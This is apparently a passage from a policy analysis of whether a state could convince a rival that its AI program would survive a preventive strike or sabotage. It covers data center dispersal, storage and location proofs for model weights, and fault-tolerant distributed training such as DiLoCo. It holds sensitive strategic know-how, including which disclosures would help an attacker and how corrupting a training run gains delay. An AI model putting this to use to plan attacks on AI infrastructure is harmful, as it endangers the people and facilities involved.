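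Official totals are weak evidence of dispersal, because they depend on what counts as a data center. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centers of all kinds in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, which would leave China with fewer than 543. Yet *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports that China had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers in 2023, along with 60 centers for "intelligent computing". A government that wanted its data centers to look dispersed could choose whichever definition gave the higher number, and most of the buildings counted might have no AI chips in them.

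### Dozens of sites or hundreds

Strategists disagree about how many of these sites an attacker would have to disable. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that data centers above ground cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, and that a single national project to build superintelligence would be easy to observe from space. They don't estimate how many sites a rival would have to disable, because they expect it to target one destabilizing project. They think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary because spying and covert sabotage would be enough to stop the project.

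Michael Mazarr, the RAND analyst who wrote *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, first raised the paper's objection about hundreds of targets in an earlier essay with two colleagues. He does not list the targets or explain the number. He also expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps in different fields, in which case the loss of any one project might not be decisive.

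Wildeford and Delaney focus on recovery in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, arguing that a country could rebuild destroyed data centers and move training elsewhere, and that new methods are making AI development less dependent on particular buildings. Doubts about success might then deter an attacker, a form of deterrence by denial. In a reply posted under the essay, a defender of MAIM argues that advanced projects need such vast concentrations of compute that states can both watch and cripple them, and that countries that value mutual vulnerability might agree to keep their compute centralized even if they no longer had to.

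Epoch's figures are consistent with both "dozens" and "hundreds". Its 96 sites are estimated to have 46% of the world's AI compute. If they have the same share of its AI power, the remainder would be nearly 18 GW, or about 350 more data centers worldwide at 50 MW each. Stopping all AI work in the United States would therefore mean disabling hundreds of sites, as Mazarr supposes. Stopping the most advanced work for a time might mean disabling far fewer, because few sites are big enough to train the largest models alone. Which number matters depends on whether a developer could keep training by combining smaller sites, and on how long the rival needs the delay to last.

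Dispersing data centers makes a bombing campaign larger, riskier and harder to pass off as limited, but it offers little protection against an insider or an intruder in a company's network. Mazarr's objection therefore applies mainly to open strikes, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can accept that there are many sites and still expect sabotage to succeed.

### Why the same map serves an attacker

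A rival gets most evidence of resilience only if the state or a company supplies it, but it can collect evidence of dispersal itself, over several years and at modest cost. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and some are free. The state cannot choose when the images are taken or leave out an awkward site.

A country whose advanced computing is visibly concentrated in three places cannot stay quiet and hope that rivals will attribute its silence to secrecy or missing records.

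But a map that proves dispersal also shows a rival where the sites are and how large each one is. Pointing out the largest sites would reveal almost nothing new, because they are fixed, enormous and in many cases publicized by companies. Explaining what each site is for would do more harm. If officials announced which data centers trained the most advanced models and which served as their backups, a rival would learn how to do more damage with fewer attacks. Yet the state would need to reveal this information to show that its sites can replace each other.

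A government could instead reveal how the compute is distributed without naming sites, for example by publishing the shares held by its largest site, its largest five and its largest twenty. Outsiders could compare those figures with their own estimates and would notice a large exaggeration but not a small one. They would learn little about what any site does.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend putting large data centers far from cities, so that an attack on one would not endanger many people. They also cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries accepted unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not concealing missile deployments. Both proposals would make data centers easier to observe, which they want because they hope to keep the sites vulnerable. A state could instead accept such flights to demonstrate resilience, by showing how many sites it has.

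### Hidden and hardened sites

Burying or concealing data centers could protect a program even if it had few sites. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this is impractical for a leading project. They estimate that underground construction would take three to five times as long as usual and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult and later expansion nearly impossible, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. But Wildeford and Delaney think a sufficiently motivated military program might use underground sites.

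A rival can often detect a hardened site, because excavating one takes years and is hard to disguise. Its depth, strength and contents are much harder to judge. The site may therefore worry a rival without convincing it that an attack would fail. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that even rumors of such fortification can frighten other states.

A state that hides its sites faces the choice between secrecy and deterrence that Green and Long described, and Mazarr's proposals do not resolve it. He recommends "hiding, concealing and dispersing" parts of the AI system, but also wants each side to be confident that the other could not cripple it. Concealment can give that confidence to the side that hides its sites, but the other side has no way to know whether it is justified.

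A state can partly get around this problem because a rival can sometimes infer that hidden capacity exists without finding it, as with North Korea after the visit to Yongbyon. If chip makers have sold a country far more chips than analysts can place in known buildings, an attacker has to allow for the missing chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that undeclared data centers are easy to detect in satellite images. Epoch's coverage suggests that this is too confident, at least for smaller sites, though intelligence agencies can see more than Epoch can.

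Chips that a rival cannot locate may be a large share of China's total. But they deter the rival only a little, because it does not know whether they are in a few powerful clusters or scattered in small lots that could never replace a leading site. The Chinese government might not know either.

### Sites on other countries' territory

A country can also place some of its compute abroad, where an attack would bring the host government into the conflict. In the earlier example, raising the cost of an attack from 12 to 14 was enough to deter an evenly divided rival. Sites abroad could add that much, but only if they do work so important that the rival would have to destroy them to achieve its aim.

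The host government's cooperation is itself evidence, because the state trying to show its resilience does not control the host. If the host confirmed that it had licensed the site, connected it to the grid and agreed to keep it open in a crisis, that would be harder to dismiss than the owner's own statement. But the host has its own relations with the attacker, and it might shut the site down when it was most needed if it feared becoming a target.

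A site's location is also weak evidence of whose program it supports. Malaysia has one of the five largest sites on Epoch's list, but it is not a treaty ally of the United States or China, and developers from either country might rent space there. Hardware also does not always stay where it arrives. Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. A rival would therefore want proof that a foreign site held the right chips and that the program could use them after an attack.

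### How the claim fares on the four tests

A rival can check dispersal better than almost anything else about a program, but the check covers buildings and power rather than chips, and its results soon go out of date. For example, two undated editions of Epoch AI's hub page give different capacities for the same leading site, 946 MW in one and 1,246 MW in the other, which lists 99 sites.

Faking whole data centers is possible but expensive. Epoch estimates that a real one costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $12 billion going to land, buildings and utility works and the rest to computing equipment. An empty shell would therefore cost roughly a third as much as a working site. To fool a rival, it would also have to draw power and give off heat for as long as the rival kept watching. A state that could afford many shells would usually do better to spend the money on chips.

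A fragile program can look dispersed more cheaply, and without deception, because companies spread data centers around a country to find power and to be near customers, whether or not the sites could replace each other. Suppose that, of the 50 fragile programs in the earlier example, 30 have too few sites and 20 have plenty of sites that cannot take over each other's work. From overhead, those 20 would look just like the resilient programs. They make up 40% of the fragile programs, so the expected delay from attacking a program that looks dispersed is 9 months. A rival that began by thinking a program was equally likely to be resilient or fragile would hold back. A rival that began by thinking only one program in five was resilient would still attack, because it holds back only if no more than about 19% of fragile programs look dispersed.

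A state can reveal that its data centers are dispersed with little risk to security, as long as it doesn't disclose what each site does. But this secrecy also hides the weaknesses that matter most: a shortage of suitable chips at the other sites, too little spare capacity, or a training run that only one campus can handle. A sceptical rival will therefore want evidence that work has moved from one site to another, not just that there are more sites.

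## Can a state prove that copies of its models would survive?

A trained model is a file, and a second copy of it costs far less than a second data center. A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, fills about 2 terabytes if each parameter takes two bytes. A checkpoint saved during training is larger because the optimizer, the software that adjusts the parameters, usually keeps two running averages for each one. Storing the parameters and both sets of averages at four bytes per number takes about 12 terabytes. That would fit on one large hard drive, and a connection of 100 gigabits per second could carry it to another site in 16 minutes.

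Training a model costs far more than storing copies of it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A developer that has spent that much will keep copies whether or not the rest of its program is fragile.

Selling a model spreads copies further, because each data center that runs it normally needs the weights on its own machines. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, reports that Amazon's Bedrock service can route requests across several regions. A description of where a provider handles requests does not prove where the chips are, but a rival can reasonably infer that a widely sold model exists in several places.

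A rival should therefore assume that copies exist, whatever the state claims. In the earlier example of 50 resilient and 50 fragile programs, suppose only two of the fragile ones lack adequate copies. Proof of copies would rule out those two, but it would lower the expected delay from an attack only from 13.5 months to 13.3, so the rival would still attack.

The proof would mean more from a program that might be keeping its newest, unreleased model in a single guarded place to prevent theft, because a rival would then have reason to doubt that the model would survive.

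### Which file, and how good is the model?

A state that wanted to offer proof would probably start by publishing a hash, a short string that software calculates from a file. Changing one number in the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a related tool, the cryptographic commitment, which mixes a random number into the calculation. The commitment reveals nothing about the file, but the file's owner cannot later pass off a different file as the original. In the paper's example, an insurance company's model has passed an audit, and customers want to know that the company is still using it.

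A hash doesn't show whether a file contains a frontier model or 2 terabytes of random numbers. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) shows how a developer could connect a hash to a performance score without releasing the weights. The method uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a calculation is correct while keeping some of its inputs secret. The developer runs the model on public test questions and produces a proof for each answer. Every proof includes the hash of the weights, so a checker can confirm that the same file gave all the answers.

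The method takes a lot of computation for language models, because each token (a word or part of a word) they generate requires a separate proof. South and colleagues demonstrated it only on small models.

Newer methods are faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs that take 41 to 59 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check, on models about a hundred times larger than those handled by any earlier system in its comparison. But each proof covers a single pass through the model, and the test inputs were synthetic. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) saves work by checking a random path through the network instead of every calculation, but it assumes that the commitment to the weights is correct. *Beyond Training* still classed zero-knowledge proofs of this kind as needing research and development, and found that none of the three vendors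 it studied most closely offered them.

Even an easy and perfect proof of a model's score would not show what a rival most wants to know, which is whether the copied file is the state's current best model. It would show only that the state has a model at least that good. A fragile program could prove that it has copies of last year's model while its newest one sits in a single building. If the score beat every published result, the rival could be confident that the copied model was near the frontier, but the state would have revealed how far its secret work had progressed, and it could still have a better model.

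A model in training raises a further problem because its file keeps changing. The state could publish a commitment every week and reveal the old files, or proofs about them, once those models were obsolete. A rival would then have a record of which models existed and when, though not of how many copies there were, and could judge whether the state's past claims had been honest.

### Proving that someone has the file

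Customers of cloud storage companies have a similar problem, since they cannot see whether a company still has their files. In *PORs*, Juels and Kaliski (2007) proposed proofs of retrievability, which let a customer confirm, without downloading a file, that an archive could return all of it.

In the simplest version, the customer calculates several hashes of the file, each with a different secret key, before giving the file to the archive. To check that the archive still has the file, the customer reveals one key and asks for the matching hash. The archive has to read the whole file to answer, which is slow, and each check uses up a key.

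In the main scheme, the customer encrypts the file, hides small check blocks at random positions, and later asks for some of them. The archive cannot tell these blocks from the rest. If it has lost a fifth of the file, each requested block has about a one-in-five chance of exposing the loss, so the archive's chance of passing 100 such checks is about two in ten billion. An error-correcting code repairs losses too small to detect this way. The extra data might add 15% to the file, or 1.8 terabytes for the 12-terabyte checkpoint.

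A rival could not use this scheme as a customer does, because the customer has the file first and prepares the checks. *Proof of Replication* (Benet, Dalrymple and Greco, 2017) describes publicly verifiable schemes, which anyone can check using public data. But it also explains that proofs of retrievability leak pieces of the file, so someone who asks enough questions can reconstruct it. That helps a customer whose archive refuses to return a file, but a state that answered a rival's questions this way would gradually hand over its model.

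The state could instead prove that it is storing an encrypted version. The rival would then have to trust that the decryption key would survive too, since the copies are useless without it. Juels and Kaliski mention a method by Shah and colleagues in which an auditor checks that a company has both the encrypted file and the key.

### Counting copies and telling them apart

A state that claims to hold ten copies of a model could keep only one and use it to answer the checks on all ten. To prevent this, Benet and colleagues proposed encoding each copy differently, with a process too slow for a cheat to recreate a missing copy before the deadline for answering. They suggested making the encoding take 10 or 100 times as long as an honest reply. Fisch (2018), in *PoReps*, concluded that such proofs "fundamentally cannot guarantee that the data is stored redundantly", and that they depend either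 on time limits or on the assumption that cheating would bring no benefit.

These schemes were designed for storage companies that might cheat to save on hard drives, a motive a state doesn't have. Twenty separate copies of the 12-terabyte checkpoint need 240 terabytes, which fits in one cabinet, so all twenty could pass the test and still be destroyed by a single fire. *How to Tell if Your Cloud Files Are Vulnerable to Drive Crashes* (Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, 2010) used response times to show that a file was spread over several drives, but that does not help if the building is lost.

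Response times can also show that copies are far apart. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if a reply over fiber arrives one millisecond after the question, the machine that sent it is at most 100 km away. The general rule is

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses the speed of light to draw a circle around each of several measuring points. The machine must be where all the circles overlap.

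Suppose computers in two cities 3,000 km apart request random pieces of the model file at the same moment, and each receives the correct pieces in 5 milliseconds. Signals travel at most about 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum. A 5-millisecond round trip therefore means that the copy answering each city is within 750 km of it, so there must be at least two copies in different places. A slow reply doesn't show that a copy is far away, because a nearby machine can wait before answering.

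Real networks make this harder. Benson, Dowsley and Shacham (2011), in *Do You Know Where Your Cloud Files Are?*, identified which Amazon location was serving content to computers across the continental United States, but *Proofs of Data Residency* warned that network noise makes accurate and reliable results difficult. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for locating chips through mobile networks, explains that the noise helps a cheat because the checker has to accept the slowest honest reply, and every extra millisecond allows the real machine to be about 100 km farther away.

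Researchers are adapting the same method to AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated its feasibility as high but its precision as relatively low. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a basic prototype works for Nvidia's H100 chips and that Nvidia is developing its own version. If these tools mature, a state could show that a copy was in the same region as chips able to run it, which would be better evidence of resilience than a copy in a vault.

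The low precision partly suits a state that wants to display its resilience, because a circle several hundred kilometers wide shows that copies are far apart without giving their addresses. But copies on disconnected drives, which are the hardest for a network intruder to reach, cannot respond within milliseconds, so the state could prove the locations only of its more exposed copies. Each proof also applies only to the moment of the test.

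### Every copy needs guarding

Each extra copy gives thieves another target. In 2024, RAND advised developers to centralize all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other protections depend on doing so. For developers facing leading cyber powers, it recommended isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At a limit of 10 megabytes per second, a thief would need more than two days to extract a 2-terabyte model, but the owner would need just as long to make an emergency copy over the same connection. RAND's advice covered only theft, copying and mimicry of the weights, not how to keep models available.

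Suppose an attack has a one-in-two chance of destroying any given copy, and each copy has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year. If these risks are independent, different arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Chance that an attack destroys the model | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 50% | 2% |
| Two copies | 25% | 4% |
| Five copies | 3% | 10% |
| Ten copies | 0.1% | 18% |
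| Five pieces, any two of which can rebuild the model | 19% | 0.4% |

Going from five copies to ten makes the model only slightly more likely to survive and nearly doubles the risk of theft. The last row is for data dispersal, a technique that Juels and Kaliski credit to the computer scientist Rabin. Dispersal greatly reduces the risk of theft, but the model is less likely to survive than with five whole copies. In practice the risks are not independent, because an intruder with an administrator's password might reach several copies at once. Extra copies would then protect the model less than the table suggests.

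Later advice still favors locking the weights away. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services. If nobody could extract the weights from such a module, the owner could not use it to make new copies after an attack and would have to store the weights in several modules in advance.

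### Giving the model away

Publishing the weights is the only complete proof that a model would survive. People in many countries would download them, and the rival could run its own copy and judge the model's quality without trusting the state. Destroying every data center in the country would not eliminate the model. RAND considers it pointless to guard particular copies of a model once it is public. It also counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, of a leading model leaking irreversibly.

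The drawback is that the rival and everyone else, including criminals, get the model without paying to train it. RAND pointed out that anyone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The developer also loses sales and cannot recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous. A state is therefore unlikely to offer this proof for a model that gives it an important advantage.

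Releasing a model also does little to protect the program from a preventive attack. The rival already has the released model, so it would gain nothing by destroying the state's copies. The rival would attack to stop the next model, and the release is not evidence that copies of that model would survive.

A cheaper option is to deposit an encrypted copy with an ally, which could then confirm that it had the file. But the ally might refuse to return it in a crisis. Juels and Kaliski make the same point about archives, which can pass every test and still withhold the files.

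### Copies of a damaged model

Storage proofs and hashes can confirm that a copy matches the original file, but they cannot show that the original was sound. If a saboteur has corrupted a training run, backups of the resulting model will contain the damage and still match its hash.

Suppose a saboteur corrupts a run on day 20 and the engineers notice on day 80. They have to go back to a checkpoint from before day 20, so they lose 60 days of work however many copies they kept. If a month of delay is worth 1 to the rival, as in the earlier example, the rival gains about 2. It would lose 12 by attacking openly and 1 by sabotaging covertly, so the gain would justify only the covert sabotage.

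The engineers can recover only if they have kept old checkpoints and can tell which ones are clean. Saving a 12-terabyte checkpoint every day for 90 days takes about 1.1 petabytes of storage, which is easy to provide for a company that can afford to train such a model. Noticing the damage is harder, because when a model learns slightly worse than expected, the engineers may take it for an ordinary disappointing result.

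If a company publishes a hash of a stored checkpoint, engineers can detect later changes to the checkpoint, because an intruder cannot alter the published hash. If the checkpoint was corrupted before it was hashed, they could repeat a stretch of training from an earlier checkpoint and compare the results. This takes computing time and works only if the software reproduces the original calculations closely enough.

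A state could reveal how far back its archive goes without much risk. Revealing how long its engineers usually take to notice a fault would be riskier, because a saboteur could use that to estimate how much time an operation might gain.

### What the files cannot restore

A copy of the weights is often more useful to a thief than to a program recovering from an attack. The thief wants to use the model as it is, which takes relatively little hardware. Twenty-five H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold a 2-terabyte model, though running it would take somewhat more chips. The program's owner wants to keep improving the model, and training a new one takes thousands of chips or more.

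A copy of the weights is usable without the optimizer's running averages, but training would resume less smoothly. Even a full checkpoint does not contain the training code, the data or the staff's unwritten knowledge.

Proving that the model files would survive an attack would do little to discourage a preventive attacker, who would want to know whether the program had other machines that could take over the training run.

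## Can training continue across many sites, and can a state prove it?

A program can continue training its newest model after losing the data center it was using in two ways. Its engineers can load the latest checkpoint at another site, if that site has enough suitable chips and the company is willing to take them off other work. Or the program can spread the training across several sites from the start, so that the others can continue when one fails. Spreading the training matters most when the model is so large that no single spare site could finish training it in a reasonable time.

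*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a developer that trains one model across many sites it controls from independent parties that pool their chips. Its examples are OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the first and INTELLECT-1, a public run over the internet, for the second. A national program would normally control its own sites, but much of the evidence that outsiders can examine comes from pooled runs.

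### Why distance slows training

Training a model takes many steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, which has one number for each parameter, indicating how to change it to improve the model's predictions. The simplest way to divide this work is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and make the same update to their copies. No group can start the next step until the average is ready, so every group waits for the slowest one, and a single failure can stop them all.

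Chips in the same data center spend little time waiting for data because the connections between them are very fast, but chips in different cities could spend most of their time waiting. The gradient for a model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, and sending it over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes 160 seconds. If the chips need 20 seconds to calculate each step, they would work for 20 seconds out of every 180. If the sites exchanged data only once every 100 steps, they would wait 160 seconds after every 2,000 seconds of work, which adds 8% to the training time.

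Those figures are for two sites. When more sites pass data around a ring, each link has to carry

2 × (number of sites − 1) / number of sites

times the size of the model. Eight sites would wait 280 seconds per exchange, adding 14%.

### Many local steps, then an average

Skipping 99 exchanges out of 100 would leave each site with a different model. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which brings the copies back together:

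1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
2. Each site takes many training steps alone, on its own share of the data.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved from the starting point.
4. The sites average these movements, apply the result to the starting parameters and begin again.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and four sites move it to 0.90, 0.94, 0.91 and 0.97. The average movement is 0.07 downward, so with plain averaging all four restart from 0.93. In practice the update also includes part of the movement from earlier rounds, which gives much better models.

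Letting each site take many steps alone changes the training calculation and lowers the model's quality somewhat. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that in the original DiLoCo experiments, each site could take up to 500 steps alone with only a small loss of quality. But the loss grows with the number of sites, and going from one to eight had the same effect as cutting the computing used for training by a factor of 1.5. If that held for a frontier model, a run that takes 100 days on one campus would need about 150 days' worth of computing to reach the same quality, a much larger penalty than the 8% for waiting.

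Later versions reduced the waiting further. One splits the model into fragments and exchanges one fragment at each step while the chips keep calculating. With 24 fragments, each would hold about 83 gigabytes of the 2-terabyte model and take 7 seconds to send. A step takes 20 seconds, so the chips would not have to wait. Developers can also compress the data. In a Google DeepMind test, shortening each number from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's error by 0.09%, but shortening it to 2 bits raised the error by 32%.

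### Carrying on without a missing site

Reducing the bandwidth a training run needs does not make it tolerant of losing a site. In the original DiLoCo, every site waits for all the others at each exchange, so if one disappears, the others stop.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that removes this dependence. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each with a full copy of the model, while a separate program called the syncer keeps a shared version. Learners report their progress after every step and continue without waiting. After a short grace period for stragglers, the syncer collects the same fragment of the model from every learner that has reported, even if there is only one. It averages these copies, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends the result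 back. A learner that returns after a long absence copies the model from a healthy learner and then applies the updates it missed.

The copying could also help a model survive an attack, because a run with eight learners at eight sites keeps eight nearly current copies without a special backup. But all eight sites have to be guarded. At the 2% annual risk of theft per copy in the earlier example, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 15%.

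To test the system, the researchers trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and simulated hardware failures. They used only thousands of chips but assumed failures at the rate expected for 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop failed chips and continue. The model's average score on text tests was 69.8, against 70.1 for a model trained conventionally without failures.

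The system tolerated failures better with more learners. Useful time rose from 70% with two learners to 93% with sixteen, because a failure interrupts half the chips with two learners but only a sixteenth of them with sixteen.

The company's announcement of *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares the 88% with 27%, the result for a conventional system that cannot drop failed chips. The comparisons with 27% and 58% are both accurate, but 58% is the fairer baseline for a well-run program. A rival that read only the announcement would overestimate what the new method adds.

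The simulated failures hit chips at random, and every failed group came back after a delay, so neither figure measures the effect of an attack. An attack could remove several sites at once for months. Douillard, Rush and colleagues also acknowledge that engineers would have to restart from a checkpoint after failures beyond the method's limits. A program would need a plan for losing the machines that run the syncer as well as for losing learners.

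Two smaller experiments are relevant to recovery. In the first, the researchers combined two generations of Google's chips, with an 18% gap in speed between the slowest and fastest, and added artificial differences in speed. The system matched the quality of a version that made learners wait for one another and left the chips idle 16% of the time. A backup site with older chips could therefore contribute to training. In the second, they added learners partway through a run. Doubling the number for part of the run cut the training time by a quarter, with no clear loss of quality. Both experiments used models of only 2 billion parameters.

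The researchers also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was about as fast as with all eight learners in one data center, while conventional training over the same connections was more than ten times slower. They call the comparison with conventional training "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large run would arrange more bandwidth in advance. The test measured speed over distance, and the evidence about failures comes from the simulations.

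### Public runs over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best public example of a training run that lost real participants. The team trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, with up to 20 sites contributing at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Anyone could join, and sites could leave at any time.

Each site trained alone for 30 steps, or 20 minutes, and then exchanged data for about 70 seconds, so the chips were calculating 94.5% of the time. The connections were slow, receiving at most 500 megabits per second and sending at most 110, so the exchange depended on heavy compression. Out of every 4,096 numbers, each site sent the 64 that had changed most and added the rest to its next update. Sending only those 64, in a shorter format, cut the data by a factor of more than 146.

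An average of about 17 sites contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. The run usually had a few more active sites than it needed, so a replacement was ready when one left. Training continued when sites were missing, but participation was low enough that the organizers had to lengthen the training schedule partway through.

Lidin and colleagues compared the finished model with others on standard tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

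| Model | Where it was trained | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Consilience | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 84.3 |

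Covenant-72B did about as well as the two models of similar size that were trained on single clusters. The comparison is loose because the models were trained on different data and LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023. Consilience scored no better than random guessing on MMLU, so training over the internet doesn't guarantee a good model.

All these runs are far smaller than those at the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet runs had used about 1,000 times less computing than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is also roughly a thousandth of Epoch's figure for Grok 4. One of the largest data centers could do that much calculation in under half an hour.

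The computing used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. Even if both trends continued, the internet runs would need at least five years to catch up. Epoch AI doubts they will catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies are unlikely to gather enough chips. It is more optimistic about bandwidth and thinks existing techniques could support much larger models.

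The distinction matters for a national program, which already has the chips, so the gap to the frontier is weaker evidence against such a program than it seems. But the gap also means that nobody has publicly shown that the methods keep their quality on a model a thousand times more expensive. Douillard, Rush and colleagues compared quality only on models of up to 9 billion parameters, where their method matched conventional training. In a separate test on a 2-billion-parameter model, the method began slightly behind conventional training and moved slightly ahead when the researchers used 50 times as much training data.

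Some kinds of training are easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and developers adjust it according to which attempts succeed. Generating the attempts takes a lot of computing but little communication, and the machines doing it can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run conducted over the internet, used more than 800 machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. If one site that generates attempts fails, the others can continue and the developer collects fewer attempts. However, Prime Intellect, the company behind the run, trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

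### Linked campuses

Large companies have another option, which is to connect their data centers with so much fiber that ordinary training works over long distances. Trade analysts at SemiAnalysis wrote in 2024 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning to train across several campuses. Microsoft has since described a network of large data centers for training across different regions. Nvidia tested the idea in 2025 by training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

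That article estimates what a very large run of this kind would need, using a hypothetical network of 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would have a combined 10 gigawatts of power, more than any single location could easily supply. They would train a 72-trillion-parameter model in about 100 days, with about 100 times the computing used to train Grok 4.

Each training step would take about 5 seconds to calculate. To keep the delay below 5%, the sites would have to exchange their gradients in less than a quarter of a second. Light in a fiber would cross the 4,800 km network in only 24 milliseconds, so distance isn't the main obstacle, but the sites would need links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million ($290 million for laying fiber and $120 million for switches), less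 than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

Cheap fiber makes this kind of training practical but not resilient. Every step needs a gradient from every site, so losing a site or a link interrupts the whole run until engineers reconfigure it. Epoch AI lists the extra points of failure as a disadvantage and expects companies to prefer single campuses until they want more power than one location can provide. A program with 23 sites could look widely dispersed but be more likely to suffer interruptions than one that trained in a single place.

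Losing a site can interrupt a training run without ending it. If engineers can restart from a checkpoint on the remaining 22 sites, the run loses some hours or days and then continues slightly slower. A run that tolerates losses automatically avoids the interruption, but it also has to continue with fewer chips.

### How much time a lost site would cost

When a run continues on the remaining chips, the extra time depends on the share of computing lost:

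extra time = time left in the run × share lost / (1 − share lost)

Suppose a run on eight equal sites has 50 days left. Losing one site adds about 7 days, losing four adds 50, and losing seven adds 350. In the earlier example, the rival gains 1 from each month of delay and loses 12 by attacking openly. Even the loss of seven sites would gain the rival slightly less than 12. The loss of one would gain it about 0.25, which is less than it would lose even by covert sabotage. If the whole run depended on one site and the program had no spare chips, work would stop until somebody built a replacement.

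The formula is optimistic. It assumes that each remaining site has enough chips to hold a full copy of the model, and that the program does not need those chips for anything else. It also ignores the loss of quality from spreading a run across sites. A program could avoid that loss by training on one campus in normal times and switching to the tolerant method only after losing that campus. The experiments in which learners joined partway suggest that such a switch might work, but a program that had never practised it would not know whether it would.

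### What a rival would accept as evidence

A published method is good evidence that something is possible, because a rival's engineers can repeat the experiment. If it works for them, they no longer have to trust Google. The 5-billion-parameter test took about 3 × 10²² operations, which is trivial for a national program.

However, a program can cite a published method it has never used. Publication mostly affects what the rival believes before it sees any display. In the earlier example, the rival holds back once it thinks the program is more than 57% likely to be resilient. If reading about the method and testing it raised the rival's estimate from 50% to 60%, that alone would deter it. The estimate should rise only for programs that have several sites with enough chips to use the method.

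Public runs add evidence that people have trained models across many sites outside a laboratory. The Covenant-72B team released checkpoints from during and after the run, so outsiders can test the model at different stages. The independent participants also have their own records of when they joined and left. A government could arrange a false account with its own contractors, but not easily with 70 strangers.

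Company statements about private runs are much weaker evidence. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* notes that Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, but says it is unclear how many there were or how far apart they were. Epoch AI reports that Google divided the later Gemini 2.5 run among nearby buildings. A company could truthfully say it trained a model in several data centers even if one power failure would have stopped them all.

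Fiber is easier to observe than software. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told Transformer that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. Such spending shows that a company wants its sites to work together, but it can mislead a rival about resilience, because conventional training across sites needs far more bandwidth than methods that tolerate the loss of a site. For eight data centers, Google DeepMind calculated that conventional training would need 198 gigabits per second and its own method 0.84. A visible new cable may therefore serve a training run that stops when one site fails, while a program that tolerates such failures may need no new cables.

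Records from a run could provide more direct evidence. The Google DeepMind system keeps an "event tape", a log of which learners took part and when their updates arrived. Engineers with the tape can repeat the run and get exactly the same numbers, which may not be possible with an ordinary run. A state could publish hashes of the tape and the checkpoints during training and later let an outside checker repeat part of the run.

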